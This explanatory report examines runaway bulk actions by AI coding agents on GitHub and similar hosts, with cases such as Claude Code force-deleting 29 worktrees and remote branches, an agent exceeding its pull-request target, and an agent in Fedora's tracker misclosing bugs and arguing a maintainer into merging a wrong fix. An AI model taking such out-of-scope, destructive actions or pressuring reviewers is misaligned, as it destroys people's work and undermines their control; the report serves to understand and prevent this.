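# Runaway Bulk Actions by AI Agents on GitHub and Other Code Hosts: Cases and Causes

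## What a runaway bulk action is, and what an agent can change on a code host

A runaway bulk action is a large set of changes that an automated program makes to a software project without any responsible person intending so many changes or such a wide reach. This report covers runaways by AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. The agents work on code hosts, services such as GitHub and GitLab where software teams store code, track bugs and review one another's changes. In a few minutes, an agent with access to a code host can propose hundreds of changes, create new projects, close or reassign bug reports, change labels or delete branches (separate lines of work). People often want bulk changes like these, so size alone does not make an action a runaway.

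A runaway bulk action meets three conditions: an agent makes many changes of one kind, the changes come from one run or from a chain of runs in which each sets off the next, and their number or extent goes beyond what anyone in charge intended. The cause may be a misread instruction, a wrong target or a loop that keeps repeating the work. The definition includes extent to cover an agent that makes the right number of changes in the wrong place. It excludes a single disastrous command, such as one that deletes a database. It also excludes a planned clean-up that renames the same setting in 2,000 projects, because someone wanted all 2,000 changed. No fixed number separates many from few, since forty wrong labels could overwhelm a small volunteer project but go almost unnoticed at a large company.

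A bulk action counts as runaway only if the people who start or administer the agent did not intend it. Maintainers, who look after a project and decide what goes into it, may also resent a deliberate flood, but that is a real and separate problem.

### What Git stores and what the host adds

Most code hosts use Git, a program that records the history of a set of files. The files and their history form a repository. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about coding agents, describes a commit as a timestamped bundle of changes with a message and an author. Zulip's *How Git is different* explains that Git stores each commit as a snapshot of the whole project, with links to existing copies of any unchanged files. A branch is a named line of commits that lets people work on a change without affecting the main version. A developer or agent usually works in a local copy, then pushes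 new commits to the remote, the shared copy on the code host.

The host adds shared records around the repository. An issue is an entry in the project's tracker, such as a bug report, with a status (open or closed), labels that sort it and an assignee who should deal with it. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change that someone reviews and then merges into the project or closes. Workflows are automated jobs that the host runs on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a new issue; GitHub's service for them is called GitHub Actions. Notifications tell people who follow a project about changes to it. Git keeps no snapshots of any of this, so if an agent closes 200 issues, the repository's commit history does not change.

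These records are also linked, so one change can affect many parts of the host. In a passage quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Vladimir Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, said a pull request can touch systems including Git storage, branch protection, Actions, search, notifications, permissions and webhooks, which are messages that the host sends to outside programs when something happens. A hundred unwanted pull requests may therefore trigger a hundred rounds of automated tests and send a hundred notifications to every follower of the project, and someone still has to read or close each pull request.

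### How an agent's command becomes a change

An agent can reach all this by several routes. It can run Git by typing commands in a shell, use the host's own command-line tool (`gh` on GitHub), or send requests to the host's API, the interface through which programs read and change what the website shows. The host can also start the agent inside a workflow, where the same tools are available. These routes overlap, since `gh` works by sending API requests. With any of them, one instruction can cover any number of items. For example, an agent can relabel 300 issues with a short loop that lists the open issues and applies the same edit to each.

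Adding a label to an issue shows how an agent changes a repository. GitHub's documentation page *Triggering a workflow* gives an example in which opening an issue starts a workflow that runs `gh issue edit` on that issue to add the label "triage". If an agent does this job, the language model can only produce the command as text, because it has no connection of its own to the repository. The program around the model either waits for a person's approval or runs the command at once, depending on its settings. The `gh` tool turns the command into a request and attaches a token, a credential that carries a set of permissions. GitHub checks that the token is valid and that its permissions cover issues in that repository. If both checks pass, GitHub adds the label, and the program reports success to the model, which chooses its next step.

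The host checks only whether the token has permission to make a request. A token that is allowed to add one label is also allowed to add 900, and nothing in the 900th request shows that it is a mistake.

The new label is itself an event, and whether it starts further workflows depends on the token used to add it. A label added with a personal access token, which a user creates and stores for the workflow, starts every workflow that listens for new labels, but one added with GITHUB_TOKEN, the credential GitHub supplies to each workflow, starts none of them. GitHub adopted this rule to prevent accidental chains of runs. There are exceptions, such as events meant to start a workflow on demand, which always do so. Also, when a workflow opens or updates a pull request with GITHUB_TOKEN, the resulting runs wait until someone with write access approves them.

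GITHUB_TOKEN lasts for at most 24 hours, and GitHub recommends a personal access token or another credential for longer jobs. The longest jobs, which often run with nobody watching, are therefore among the most likely to lose the protection GITHUB_TOKEN provides.

Even without a loop, one action can start several workflow runs. In another of GitHub's examples, a workflow runs whenever an issue is opened or labeled. Opening one issue with two labels starts three runs, one for the issue and one for each label. An agent using a personal token would therefore start 300 runs by opening a hundred such issues. If each run called an agent, there would be 300 more chances for an agent to act on a misunderstanding.

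The model chooses the next command, the surrounding program runs it, and the host checks each request separately. None of these steps counts the total changes, so if the work should stop at 50 issues, someone has to add that limit.

The host's rate limits are the closest thing to a built-in check on bulk actions. According to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, a user's tokens share a limit of 5,000 requests an hour, or 15,000 for certain apps belonging to large corporate customers. GITHUB_TOKEN is normally limited to 1,000 an hour for each repository. GitHub separately limits requests that create content, generally to 80 a minute and 500 an hour, with lower limits for some kinds of content.

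The limits exist to prevent abuse and keep the service available, and they are generous for an ordinary project. A runaway that opens 400 issues in an hour stays within the general limit of 500, and one that runs at that limit can create 12,000 items in a day. When a program exceeds the limit, GitHub returns an error and tells it to wait before trying again. A program that follows this instruction pauses, then continues making the same mistake. GitHub may ban a program that keeps sending requests without waiting, but a runaway that waits can avoid that ban.

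### Two floods that fall outside the definition

High volume alone does not make a bulk action a runaway. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, received about two pull requests a week in December 2025 and 3,400 a week by February 2026. *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* (Bathija, 2026) reports that maintainers merged about 48% of pull requests before the surge and fewer than 9.3% after it. At the February volume, that means roughly 3,000 a week went unmerged. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells automated pull request review and counts OpenClaw among the projects it reviews, so he has unusually good data but also an interest in the problem looking serious.

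People's coding agents wrote many of these proposals, and some duplicated each other. More than ten people tried to add the same search provider, four of them in pull requests with identical titles, and six people separately fixed one bug in another search integration. Each sender gave an agent a task and wanted the pull request it produced. No single run produced the 3,400, so stopping any one agent would have made hardly any difference. This makes the case closer to junk mail than to a runaway bulk action. Bathija also compares it to junk mail, and he expects projects to start filtering contributors by reputation.

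One contributor in the same data is harder to classify. This person submitted 106 pull requests in a single day, with a median gap of three seconds. Nobody reads a proposal in three seconds, so a program must have sent them. Whether this was a runaway bulk action depends on whether the contributor wanted all 106 or wanted a handful and stopped watching, which is unclear from the data. A three-second gap works out to about 20 pull requests a minute, a quarter of GitHub's general limit for new content.

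The second case began in late March 2026, when the Australian developer Zach Manson found an advertisement in one of his pull requests. A coworker had asked Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, to fix a typo in it. Copilot had also inserted a line recommending Raycast, a productivity app, with an install link. TechSpot reported that a search of GitHub found more than 11,000 pull requests with nearly the same message, and other searches found similar tips for other products.

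Manson at first suspected corrupted training data or a planted instruction, but Martin Woodward, GitHub's vice president of developer relations, wrote that Copilot had for some time put tips into pull requests that it opened itself. GitHub then let users call Copilot into any pull request by mentioning it, and the tips began to appear in those pull requests too. Tim Rogers, who manages the product, said the tips were meant to teach people new ways to use the agent, and that letting Copilot alter pull requests written by humans had been "the wrong judgment call". GitHub turned the tips off.

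The 11,000 insertions came from thousands of separate requests by separate users, not from one run or a chain of runs, and in each request Copilot did what its makers had built it to do. A limit on the length of a run, or on the number of changes in it, would have caught none of them, and the fix was a change to the product. The case arguably shares one feature with runaways, which is that the tips reached further than GitHub's staff had thought through. Manson's complaint bears more directly on runaways. He had not known that the Copilot integration could edit other people's descriptions and comments, and people tend not to notice permissions of that kind until something uses them.

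### The traffic that hides a runaway

Anyone watching for a runaway has to pick it out of the large volume of ordinary agent traffic. In late October 2026, GitHub published *Octoverse* (2026), its yearly account of activity on the site. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives the main figures. In September, 110 million pull requests began with an agent's draft, about six times as many as in March, and the share of all pull requests that began this way rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same months. At an even pace, 110 million a month is about 2,500 a minute, so a runaway that opened 500 pull requests would add as many as GitHub's agents normally produce in twelve seconds.

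Other kinds of change have also grown. In the twelve months to the end of September, GitHub recorded 1.3 billion merged pull requests and 17.9 billion pushes. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, notes that the pushes outnumber those of 2024 and 2025 combined. Willison, who attended a Microsoft executive's presentation of the report, recorded 30.3 million new repositories a month. At about a million a day, a few hundred unwanted repositories would not stand out. GitHub added 4 million processor cores over the year to keep up with the load, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*.

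GitHub's commit counts all show steep growth, but they are too inconsistent to give an exact rate. GitHub put the total for September 2026 at 7.38 billion, five or six times that of a year earlier, which implies well over a billion commits in September 2025 alone. Yet in April 2026 its chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, had spoken of 1 billion commits in the whole of 2025. The two figures were almost certainly counted differently. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* gives 1.4 billion commits a month in April and 2.9 billion by August, so either commits more than doubled within weeks or the counting method changed again.

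An outside measurement supports the general picture for pull requests. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, which tracks the marks agents leave on public pull requests, found them on 32.5% of its sample up to 27 September. I would expect this figure to be lower than GitHub's, since GitHub generally counts private repositories too and some agents' work carries no mark. The tracker also shows that agents open only 2.1% fewer pull requests at weekends than on weekdays, so a burst of activity at 3 a.m. on a Sunday is less unusual than it once was.

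A runaway bulk action is easier to spot in a single project than across the whole site, because 300 new issues overnight stand out in a tracker that usually gets five a week. But even in a single project, it has become harder to tell whether a night's activity is normal. EconoTimes reports that, among repositories created during the year, those with a configuration file for agents averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. Busy projects may simply be more likely to adopt agents, but normal activity is hard to judge either way.

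## Misread instructions: the wrong thing done to every item

Many runaways begin with the instruction, which can lead to too many changes in three ways. An agent may widen the goal and do more than the person asked. A person may set a goal with no stopping point, so the agent keeps going as long as it finds something to do. Or an agent may misread a rule, such as one defining when a bug counts as fixed, and apply the misreading to every item on a list. Each change can look reasonable on its own, so people tend to notice the mistake only after the agent has repeated it many times.

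### Small requests that grow

One developer reportedly asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to promote a TikTok video and woke up to 48 pull requests across the organization's repositories. The only source for this anecdote is a summary of a Reddit post. Without the wording of the request and a record of the agent's steps, nobody can tell whether the agent went beyond a narrow request or followed a broad one. If the story is accurate, the agent's access probably explains why there were so many pull requests, because an agent that can write to every repository can make the same unwanted change in each.

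Better evidence comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which includes an example adapted from the company's internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the branches in their local copy, which they could delete without affecting anyone else. Deleting remote branches removes them for everyone who uses the repository.

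Anthropic distinguishes overeager behavior, in which an agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes, in which it is wrong about what an action will affect. The company classes the deletion of remote branches as overeager but also attributes it to "a misinterpreted instruction", and the two explanations call for different remedies. Showing an agent who owns a branch might stop it from deleting a colleague's branch by mistake, but an overeager agent could delete the branch anyway.

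*The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) describes how a request to remove one worktree grew to cover all of them. A worktree is an extra working folder attached to a repository, which lets a developer keep several branches open at once. Gaubert, a developer at the software company Mergify, had about 30, several with uncommitted work. He asked Claude Code to remove one whose folder no longer existed. The agent did so with Git's `--force` option, then offered to remove "the ones you don't need anymore". He replied, "Yeah go ahead." The agent then wrote a loop that force-removed every worktree in the directory, deleting all 29 active ones and their uncommitted changes within about thirty seconds.

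The offer covered only worktrees that Gaubert no longer needed, but the loop didn't check whether each one was still needed. The agent also reused the `--force` option from the first removal. Git normally refuses to remove a worktree with uncommitted changes, but `--force` overrides this. The option did no harm the first time because the folder was already gone, but in the loop it disabled the one check that would have saved the work.

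Gaubert puts much of the blame on himself, writing that the agent took his words literally and that he had not meant what he said. This seems too generous to the agent, because the offer he accepted, taken literally, covered only worktrees he did not need, and the agent never worked out which those were. He has more reason to blame himself for his approvals. After the agent had worked reliably for weeks, he had stopped reading the commands Claude Code showed him, and because the whole loop was a single command, one approval covered 29 deletions. The damage stayed on his own disk, and the last commits on each branch survived. A similar loop over remote branches would have affected his colleagues too.

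In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents go beyond a harmless request. They call an action overeager if the request did not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it changed something or read something sensitive. They built 500 test scenarios, all of which an agent could complete without any such action, and ran about 7,500 trials on four agent products (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) with six models. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the fifth file.

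Qu and colleagues' most useful result for bulk work comes from pairs of requests that differed only in whether they included a block of text stating what the user had agreed to. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the scenarios without the block and in none with it. Their statistical test uses only the pairs in which the two versions gave different results, and its outcome implies 13 such pairs out of about 76. If the block made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 13 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.00024. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the number of cases is small. Removing the block also raised the rate of overstepping on the other models they compared, by between 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points.

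Qu and colleagues present this mainly as a warning to people who design tests, because an agent told its limits in the prompt no longer has to infer them. The result is also good news for anyone who wants an agent to stay within bounds, because a few sentences about scope, which people rarely write, prevented most of the overreach.

The program around the model mattered at least as much. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of trials, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the product. These trials used local files in isolated test environments, so the rates may not carry over to code hosts. The rates also do not measure scale, because a trial with a single out-of-scope action counts as overeager just as Gaubert's loop would have with its 29 deletions.

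### A target with no end

In the next case the agent did roughly what its operator wanted, and the difficulty was knowing when it should stop. On 2 September 2026 Kit Langton, a developer at Anomaly, told the maintainers of Effect, a TypeScript library, that he had found a bug in its message queue, which could deliver the same message more than once. He had then set agents to look for similar bugs, and they had found more. *Astra vs. The Boys* (Arnaldi, 2026) describes what followed. Arnaldi is on the Effect team and cheerfully admits he encouraged the flood of pull requests, but his totals come from a check of every one that Langton opened.

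Tim Smart, who reviewed nearly all of them, was glad of the help. A colleague had once sent him about 100 audit pull requests a day, and he asked that this not happen again. Langton gave his agent, which ran on OpenAI's Astra model, a target of 99.

About an hour and a half later, 30 pull requests had arrived. That evening Langton wrote, "uh oh I forgot to check on the session", and shared a report from the agent that listed 43, of which the maintainers had already merged 31. By the next morning the agent's count had reached 106. Langton's agent opened 91 pull requests on 2 September, 84 on 3 September and 31 on 4 September. Including one earlier fix from August, the total was 207. The maintainers merged 195 and closed 12.

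Smart had given the most he could tolerate in a day, and the agent took that figure as a target. The figure also set no limit on the total. When the count passed 99 overnight, it was unclear whether the agent had broken its limit until Smart later said he had meant 99 a day.

A search for bugs has no natural end either, because an agent can nearly always find a smaller flaw. Smart asked Langton to stop on 4 September because the pull requests were "starting to get exotic" and dealt with rare cases in Effect's internal tools. Work within a single pull request could also go further than needed. One small fix to the handling of line endings came with 90 test cases, of which Smart kept three.

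The target was also the wrong measure for managing test capacity. The automated tests for each pull request run on machines called runners, and GitHub limits how many a project can use at once. On 3 September the queue of pull requests used up Effect's allowance, and new ones arrived faster than the runners could test them. Namespace.so, a company that rents out such machines, donated more within about half an hour, but few volunteer projects could count on such help.

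Effect merged 94.2% of the pull requests. Smart thought the findings were good, but wrote afterwards that he "had to fix up every PR because the quality was average". His own group of agents, The Boys, helped by revising the patches according to his comments. He merged 193 of the 195 himself, and at least one merged patch needed a correction less than twelve minutes later. The merge rate therefore reflects the value of the bug reports and the work Smart put in, and is a poor guide to how many patches the project could have accepted as they arrived.

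This was a large run that people wanted, though its high volume, the session its operator forgot and the resource that ran out might suggest a runaway. Langton had chosen a number, and the agent did not exceed it on any single day. The maintainers had invited the work and asked for more, and one of them called 43 pull requests "rookie numbers". When Smart had seen enough, one message ended the run.

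The agent was less tightly controlled than the participants' good humor suggests. If Langton meant 99 in total, the agent exceeded its target during the first night, and Smart approved the excess only afterwards. During the forgotten session, only the target in the instruction limited the number. Unlike the case of the contributor who sent OpenClaw 106 pull requests in a day, this one has a chat history that records what each person wanted and when.

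### Fedora's bugs and the meaning of "fixed"

Fedora is a version of the Linux operating system. Like other Linux distributions, it packages programs written by independent projects and ships them together. Its developers call the original projects upstream and Fedora's own packages downstream. A fix usually appears upstream first and reaches Fedora's users only when someone updates the package. Fedora tracks its bugs in Bugzilla.

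On 27 May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on testing for Fedora, wrote to a contributor named Nathan Giovannini and copied the message to two of Fedora's mailing lists. Giovannini's account appeared to be running an AI agent to resolve bugs, and Williamson called the results "kind of erratic". He made four complaints:

1. The account had assigned dozens of bugs to itself. In Fedora's tracker, the assignee should be someone who can resolve the bug in Fedora, and as far as Williamson could tell the account maintained none of the affected packages.
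2. It had closed several bugs as soon as it proposed a fix upstream, or as soon as the upstream project merged one. At that point Fedora's users do not yet have the fix. The right status is POST, and the bug should stay open until the repaired package reaches Fedora's stable release.
3. It had closed several bugs as NOTABUG, a status for reports that describe no real fault, in packages that it did not own. Some of its comments merely restated the report. Another blamed a computer's firmware with complete confidence and advised the user to install a driver, which Williamson considered difficult and potentially harmful.
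4. It had submitted incorrect fixes and answered objections with generated arguments that, in his words, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

The first two complaints seem to come from applying an ordinary convention where it doesn't fit. In many projects, people assign a bug to themselves to show that they are working on it, and close it once the fix is in. That works when the tracker and the code belong to the same project. In Fedora, the fix and the bug report are often in different projects, so an agent that follows the usual convention will make the same mistake on one bug after another. Its closing comment may even be true, since the upstream project has merged a fix.

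The fourth complaint concerned fewer items but more damage. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) reports that it involved a pull request to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. The description said the patch fixed a bug that made installation fail, but the patch preserved a seemingly unrelated startup option. An Anaconda developer wrote to the list that the team had spent a lot of time on what first looked like an eager newcomer. The developer described the replies as "a bit weird, but still *plausible*" and said the contributor never ignored a question. The team reverted the change, but Borisov reports in *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* that two related pull requests had already gone out in Anaconda 45.5, released two days earlier.

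Williamson traced the first suspicious change, an unexplained edit to a bug's severity and priority, to 7 April. The first reassignment came on 12 May, fifteen days before his message, and others followed regularly. Dozens of reassignments over fifteen days is only a few a day, which a busy human contributor could match, so only a very strict rate limit would have caught the agent. Any single reassignment might have passed for a misunderstanding, but Williamson went through the account's history and found the same mistake repeatedly.

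It remains unclear who was running the agent. Later the same day, a reply from Giovannini's address said that someone had compromised his credentials and that he had since regained control of his accounts. Williamson was unsure whether to believe this because the GitHub account that the reply named as genuine was an hour old, and the recent emails did not read like Giovannini's earlier ones. He wrote on Fedora's lists that Giovannini might be telling the truth, that he might have been running the agent all along, or that an attacker might still control his email and be writing in his name. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* treats the theft of the account as a fact, but the thread does not establish it.

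Some people suspected a deliberate attempt to build trust, as in the attack on xz, a widely used compression tool. The xz attacker made helpful contributions to the project for a long time before hiding a backdoor in its code, which was discovered in 2024. The Anaconda developer said an automated attempt of this kind could look very similar to what his team had just seen, but that he was not saying this was one. In the Hacker News discussion that tanelpoder opened, one commenter was far more certain, calling the episode an early experiment in such an attack and saying the agent had obeyed its commands. Others replied that nobody had confirmed this and that the contributor might be covering up for an agent he had failed to supervise.

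Some evidence supports the suspicion. The account had a real history going back to at least 2016, which makes it more useful to an impostor than a new one, and related accounts approached other projects, including one that handles administrator rights on the LXQt desktop. But someone trying to earn trust quietly would have little reason to take over dozens of strangers' bugs, and Williamson added that nothing he had found so far looked "outright *malicious*". Carelessness seems the simpler explanation for the behavior in the tracker, though the odd emails remain unexplained.

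Whether the case counts as a runaway depends on who directed the agent and why. It was a runaway if Giovannini set an agent to fix bugs and it broke Fedora's rules across the tracker, but not if an attacker used the agent to create a long trail of plausible activity, because it then did what the attacker wanted. Responsibility also depends on who was behind it. It's FOSS notes that Fedora's policy on AI-assisted contributions holds the human contributor accountable, which leaves the project with no one to hold accountable when the contributor is an impostor. In either case, the tracker contained the same mistakes, and each affected bug had to be checked.

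### Mass closures that people wanted

Closing hundreds of bug reports can also be what a project needs. Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, had 2,244 open issues on 10 August 2026. Many repeated other reports or described bugs that had already been fixed, which made the ones that still mattered hard to find. About three weeks later, the maintainers had closed 1,462 issues, including some outside the main review (Hernanz, 2026, *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month*).

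In January 2025, the project had begun marking issues as stale after two years without activity, later 18 months, and closing them after a grace period. This helped bring the backlog down from 3,109, but it also closed reports that should have stayed open. The rule treated inactivity as a sign that an issue no longer mattered, so it couldn't distinguish a real bug that nobody had looked at from one that had been fixed long ago. The mistake was the maintainers' choice of rule, since no language model was involved and the automation carried out the rule correctly.

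For the second attempt, the team built an agent to investigate each issue. It read the discussion, searched for related fixes and, where necessary, tried to reproduce the bug on the reported version and on current versions. It then looked for evidence against its own first conclusion. An investigation took 30 minutes on average, and as many as 200 ran at once. The agent could not close issues. It queued its findings, and maintainers read the evidence before acting. This led to about 58 closures a day over the 25 days to 4 September, few enough that a small team could plausibly read the evidence for each.

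Of the closed issues, the agent classed 543 as already fixed, 278 as duplicates and 237 as expected behavior. Anyone who disagreed with a closure had 14 days to ask for the issue to be reopened, and by 4 September people had reopened three. Hernanz's conclusion that the team "got most of the decisions right" is fair, but the resulting figure of 99.8% measures how rarely anyone objected. To object, someone must still care about the issue, read the notification and reply in time. Many people who reported a bug years ago will have moved on, even if the bug remains. People also still had time to object to closures from the last two weeks of the period.

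OpenClaw, the AI assistant discussed earlier for its flood of pull requests, went faster. It created the repository for ClawSweeper, a bot that reviews and closes issues and pull requests, on 23 April 2026. According to Machine Heart's *AI‑Powered Bot ClawSweeper Closes 4,000 OpenClaw Issues in One Day*, the bot ran up to 50 copies of Codex in parallel and spent at most ten minutes on each item. Remote OpenClaw recorded that the project's public status page at one point showed 3,907 closed items and another 3,380 proposed closures in the queue.

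The project's founder, Peter Steinberger, wanted this. In a post that Reece (2026) quotes, he wrote that about 100 copies of Codex were constantly reviewing every pull request and issue, and that when someone fixes a bug, the bot will eventually find the six-month-old report about it and close that too. He was trying to find out how people would build software if the cost of running AI models did not matter. So when his bot closed a report for one of its permitted reasons, it did what he intended, even if the person who had reported the bug was surprised.

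Those reasons are fairly narrow. The bot may close an item if the main version of OpenClaw already has the feature, if the problem no longer occurs there, if the item duplicates another, or if the idea belongs in a plugin. It may also close an item that has been stale for more than 60 days and lacks the information needed to check it. Requiring both is safer than closing items for inactivity alone, though 60 days is much shorter than the 18 months that proved too blunt for Next.js. The bot never automatically closes items that maintainers opened.

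According to ClawSweeper's documentation, a review can only propose a change, and a separate step checks the item's current state just before acting. This protects someone who adds new information between the review and the closure. It doesn't catch the bot's misjudgments, because an item misjudged an hour ago will still look the same. Machine Heart's description of the process doesn't mention a person approving closures. Nobody could have read them all anyway, since reviewing 4,000 in an eight-hour day would mean judging more than eight a minute.

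The bot paused for five seconds before each closure. For 4,000 items, the pauses add up to about five and a half hours, so the whole batch still fits into a day.

### What a small error rate costs

Neither project has published a measured error rate for its closures. A rule that is right for 97% of items would wrongly close about 44 of 1,462 issues and 120 of 4,000.

| Share of closures that are right | Wrong closures among 1,462 (Next.js) | Wrong closures among 4,000 (ClawSweeper) |
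|---|---|---|
| 90% | 146 | 400 |
| 97% | 44 | 120 |
| 99% | 15 | 40 |
| 99.8% | 3 | 8 |

A person who triaged ten issues a day at 97% accuracy would make about one mistake every three days, and the people affected could complain before the next one. At the same accuracy, ClawSweeper would make 120 mistakes before most of the people affected had read their email. Next.js has since adopted a slower routine, in which agents close up to 25 of the clearest cases a week without waiting for a maintainer. One advantage is that mistakes would be spread out. At 97% accuracy, the agents would make up to about 39 wrong closures a year, an average of less than one a week.

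These sums assume that each issue has an independent 3% chance of being handled wrongly. In that case, the number of errors for Next.js would usually fall between about 31 and 57. A misread rule, however, can cause the same error on many issues at once. If the Next.js agent had treated a proposed fix as a finished one, much as the agent in Fedora's tracker did, the mistake could have affected any of the 543 issues it classed as already fixed, however accurate the agent was on other kinds of issue.

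Rewind's *When an AI coding agent closes 400 Jira issues by mistake* (2026) gives an extreme illustration. An agent told to clean up stale issues in Jira, an issue tracker, closes 400 issues in three minutes. Only about 30 are stale, and the other 370 have engineers assigned and work under way. The article suggests that the agent might have taken "stale" to mean untouched for 30 days. At 97% accuracy, the same run would have closed 12 issues wrongly.

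The story should not count as a documented incident. Rewind sells the remedy the article recommends, backup software that restores individual Jira issues. The article names no company, refers to the "400-issue scenario", and says the agent worked across twelve projects in one passage and three in another. The story does show how many items a single definition can affect, and the inactivity rule at Next.js is a real, milder example of the same error.

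A spot check is much better at catching a misread rule than scattered mistakes. Someone who looks at 20 random closures from a batch with a 3% error rate has a 54% chance of seeing no mistakes. In Rewind's scenario, where more than nine closures in ten are mistakes, the first one or two would almost certainly reveal the problem. Even if a misreading affected only the 37% of Next.js closures in the "already fixed" group, the chance of missing it in a sample of 20 would be about one in 10,000. But the reviewer has to know the correct rule. A reviewer new to Fedora who saw a bug closed with a link to a merged upstream fix would probably have approved it.

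## Wrong targets: changes that land in the wrong repository, branch or folder

An agent can understand its instruction and still make the change in the wrong place. Most commands leave out part of their target, and the tool fills in the rest from the current folder, its checked-out branch and settings that may be months old. If any of these differs from what the agent assumes, it can make a correct change to the wrong project, and a loop can repeat the mistake in many more. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) labels such mistakes "wrong target" and finds them slightly more common than any other cause among incidents that did real-world harm.

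### How a command finds its target

Git first looks for a repository in the working directory, the folder where a command runs. If that folder has a `.git` entry, which marks the top of a repository, Git uses that repository. If not, it checks each parent folder in turn until it finds a repository or runs out of folders. This lets a developer run `git commit` from any subfolder of a project, but it also means that a command run in the wrong folder may use a repository nobody intended. For example, some developers keep their whole home folder under Git to track their settings files. On their machines, a stray commit made outside any project goes into the home folder's repository.

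Environment variables, named values that a shell passes to the programs it starts, can override the search. The table gives the usual order for `git` and `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool.

| What the command leaves out | Where the tool gets it |
|---|---|
| Repository on disk, for `git` | `GIT_DIR` if it has a value, otherwise the working directory or the nearest parent folder with a repository |
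| Branch, for `git commit` and `git push` | The branch that is open in that folder |
| Remote, for `git push` | The remote configured for that branch, otherwise usually `origin` |
| Repository on GitHub, for `gh` | `GH_REPO` if it has a value, otherwise the default saved for that local copy, otherwise its remotes |

In the examples on GitHub's *gh issue create* manual page, a developer runs the command in a project folder without naming a repository, and the issue appears in that project's tracker. The `-R` option selects a different repository and overrides `GH_REPO`.

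A folder can have only one branch checked out at a time. If two agents share a folder and one switches branches, the other's next commits go to the new branch without warning. By default, a plain `git push` sends only the current branch, and Git refuses the push if that branch is set to follow one with a different name on the remote. This check catches some mix-ups, but it doesn't stop an agent that mistakes `main` for its own branch from pushing to `main`.

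Working from a fork can also send issues and pull requests to the wrong repository. A fork is a copy of a repository under a different account, often made to propose changes to the original. When a developer downloads a fork with `gh repo clone`, `gh` adds the original project as a second remote called `upstream` and makes it the default for issues and pull requests. A plain `git push` still goes to the fork. This suits someone who wants to contribute to the original, but it can cause problems for a company that has built its own product on a fork. If the company asks an agent to file 50 bugs, `gh issue create` will try to put them all in the original project's tracker, where that project's maintainers will have to deal with them, unless someone has changed the default.

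### A correct loop in the wrong folder

Suppose a developer keeps local copies of twelve repositories side by side in a folder called `/work`. One of them, `website`, has a `plugins` folder with six plugins in it. The developer asks an agent to open an issue about an outdated license for each plugin. The agent is in `/work` and writes this:

```
cd website/plugins
for d in */; do
  (cd "$d" && gh issue create --title "Update license: $d" --body "See LICENSE")
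done
```

The first line changes the working directory. The wildcard `*/` then matches every folder inside it, so the loop visits the six plugins in turn. None of the plugins is its own repository, so each search moves up through the parent folders and finds `website`. All six issues therefore go into one tracker, as the developer wanted.

Now suppose a colleague renamed `plugins` to `extensions` last week. The `cd` command prints an error, but a shell normally carries on to the next line. The agent is still in `/work`, where `*/` stands for the twelve repositories. The loop enters each one and runs `gh`, so twelve projects each receive an issue with a title such as "Update license: billing/". If two of the twelve are forks that the developer downloaded with `gh`, their issues go to the original projects. `gh` prints a web address for each issue, so the run looks successful unless the agent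 compares the repository names. If the loop deleted the remote branch `preview` instead of creating issues, it would delete that branch in every repository that has one.

The folder change can also succeed but be lost before the next command, because some agent programs start a new shell for each tool call. If the agent uses `cd` to enter `website/plugins` in one call and runs the loop in another, the loop starts in `/work` and opens the same twelve issues, this time without an error message.

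Joining the `cd` and the loop with `&&` would prevent the first version of the accident, because the loop would run only if the `cd` succeeded. It would not help in the second version, where the `cd` did succeed. Adding `-R` with the name of the website's repository would put every issue in the right tracker, but the loop would still create twelve issues, at least ten of them about things that are not plugins.

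The agent can prevent both versions by running `git rev-parse --show-toplevel` immediately before the loop, in the same tool call, and continuing only if it prints `/work/website`. The command prints the top folder of the current repository. `/work` is not in a repository, so the command fails there and the loop never starts. This check does not cover `GH_REPO`. If an earlier task left that variable pointing at another project, six correctly titled issues would still go there, so a careful agent would also use `-R`.

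### Lists that include too much

The loop that Gaubert describes, which deleted 29 worktrees, ran in the right repository but had a faulty list of targets. The pattern `.claude/worktrees/*/` matched every folder in Claude Code's worktree directory, and a folder's location doesn't show whether anyone still needs it.

The first request in that session arose because of a Git safeguard. Git normally refuses to open the same branch in two worktrees, so that work in one folder doesn't move the branch under the other. The folder for a worktree called `gifted-babbage` was gone, but Git's records still listed it as having `main` open, so Gaubert could not switch to `main` anywhere else. The command `git worktree prune` is meant for this situation and clears only the records of worktrees whose folders are gone, so it could not have affected the 29 that were in use. The agent instead used `git worktree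 remove --force`, which works on any worktree, and then put the same command in a loop. The deleted work had not been committed, so Git had no copy to restore.

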